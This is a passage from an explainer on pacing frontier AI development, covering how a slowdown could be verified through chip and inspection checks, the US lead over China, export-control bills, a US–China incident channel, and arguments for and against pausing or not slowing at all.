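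This is a serious objection to limiting a rate, but a waiting period is easier to check. An evaluator inside the company could see which model the researchers used on a given day. The rule would still have loopholes. The wait starts when training ends, so a developer could keep training a finished model a little longer and use it in the meantime. It could also claim that the new model was not much more capable than the last one.

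Chip records alone would not expose a determined cheat. A developer with a million chips could secretly use the 29,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations, about 3% of its total, while the rest served customers. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. They could sample the operators' records, compare them with electricity use and interview staff. A cheat could evade any one of these checks, but would have to falsify the evidence for all of them consistently.

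Only parts of a system for verifying a slowdown exist. Anthropic and OpenAI have embedded evaluators, and Nvidia plans to make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. No international body has the right to inspect data centres for compliance with a slowdown, and no evaluator is publicly known to have employee-like access at a Chinese developer. Anthropic has said it would expect to pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, but those developers currently have no way to prove that they have paused.

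### Would China overtake the United States?

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the lead is larger, especially if it is measured by whether Chinese developers could push the frontier much further by themselves. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which matters more than the ranking of today's models if both sides keep building larger ones.

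If Amodei is right about the gap and Chinese developers do not slow down at all, a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of the American lead. A 90-day wait for each new model could erase a six-month lead in two generations, while a 60-day wait would take six generations to erase a 12-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller because researchers could continue working without the newest model during a waiting period. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. A short slowdown therefore seems tolerable, but a long one by the United States alone does not.

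Amodei would protect the lead with stricter chip controls. He supports three bills, the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Supporters of the bills want their terms included in the year-end defence bill. The defence bill was not final at the start of December, but the Republican Speaker and the House Democratic leader both favoured adding chip restrictions. The latest AI OVERWATCH text would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them remotely. The Chip Security Act, as first introduced, would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location, which could also help inspectors verify a slowdown.

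Current policy is looser. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If they all matched the chips in the example above, they could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the chip at the centre of the dispute. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

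Export controls may make it harder to get China's agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The New Indian Express cites a game-theory preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In one of the preprint's scenarios, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting once it sees a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If that is right, the US should restrict chips and also share evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing, an idea Amodei covered in one sentence.

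### The dialogue with Beijing

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. By early December neither government was publicly known to have accepted any limit on AI development as a result.

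The incident channel could be useful without such a limit. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Neither side would have to reveal how its models work. The channel is less ambitious than even the first level of Amodei's plan, but governments that cannot exchange reliable warnings are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

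### Stopping altogether, or not slowing at all

Some people think pacing is far too weak. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tens of thousands of people signed, but Felstead notes that no developer paused. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed that letter when the Center for AI Safety wrote about it. CityNews reports that in December 2026 a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also want their companies to stop training new models.

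Their best argument is that pacing assumes developers will notice in time when a model has become too dangerous. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei has not explained how the company would know it had reached that point. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included China, since the fear of losing to China is no argument against such a pause.

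Opponents of any slowdown say it would cost lives. The investor Marc Andreessen has suggested that slowing AI down is akin to murder, according to Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. The cost could be real. If a future model led to a treatment that saved 100,000 people a year, a three-month delay would cost 25,000 lives. But the same delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed a billion people by more than

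25,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0025%

The calculation shows that Andreessen's argument holds only if the danger is extremely small or the delay is useless. It cannot show that a delay is worthwhile, because nobody can estimate such small changes in risk. A useless delay is the more realistic possibility, since three months help only if researchers use them to make the next model safer. Doctors could keep using existing models during a slowdown at the frontier.

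The security argument against slowing down is that the United States would be helpless if China led. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that in that case "nothing else would matter". His view makes any agreement harder, because a government that expects to lose everything if it falls behind has little reason to trust a rival's promise, however good the inspections are. But in a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.
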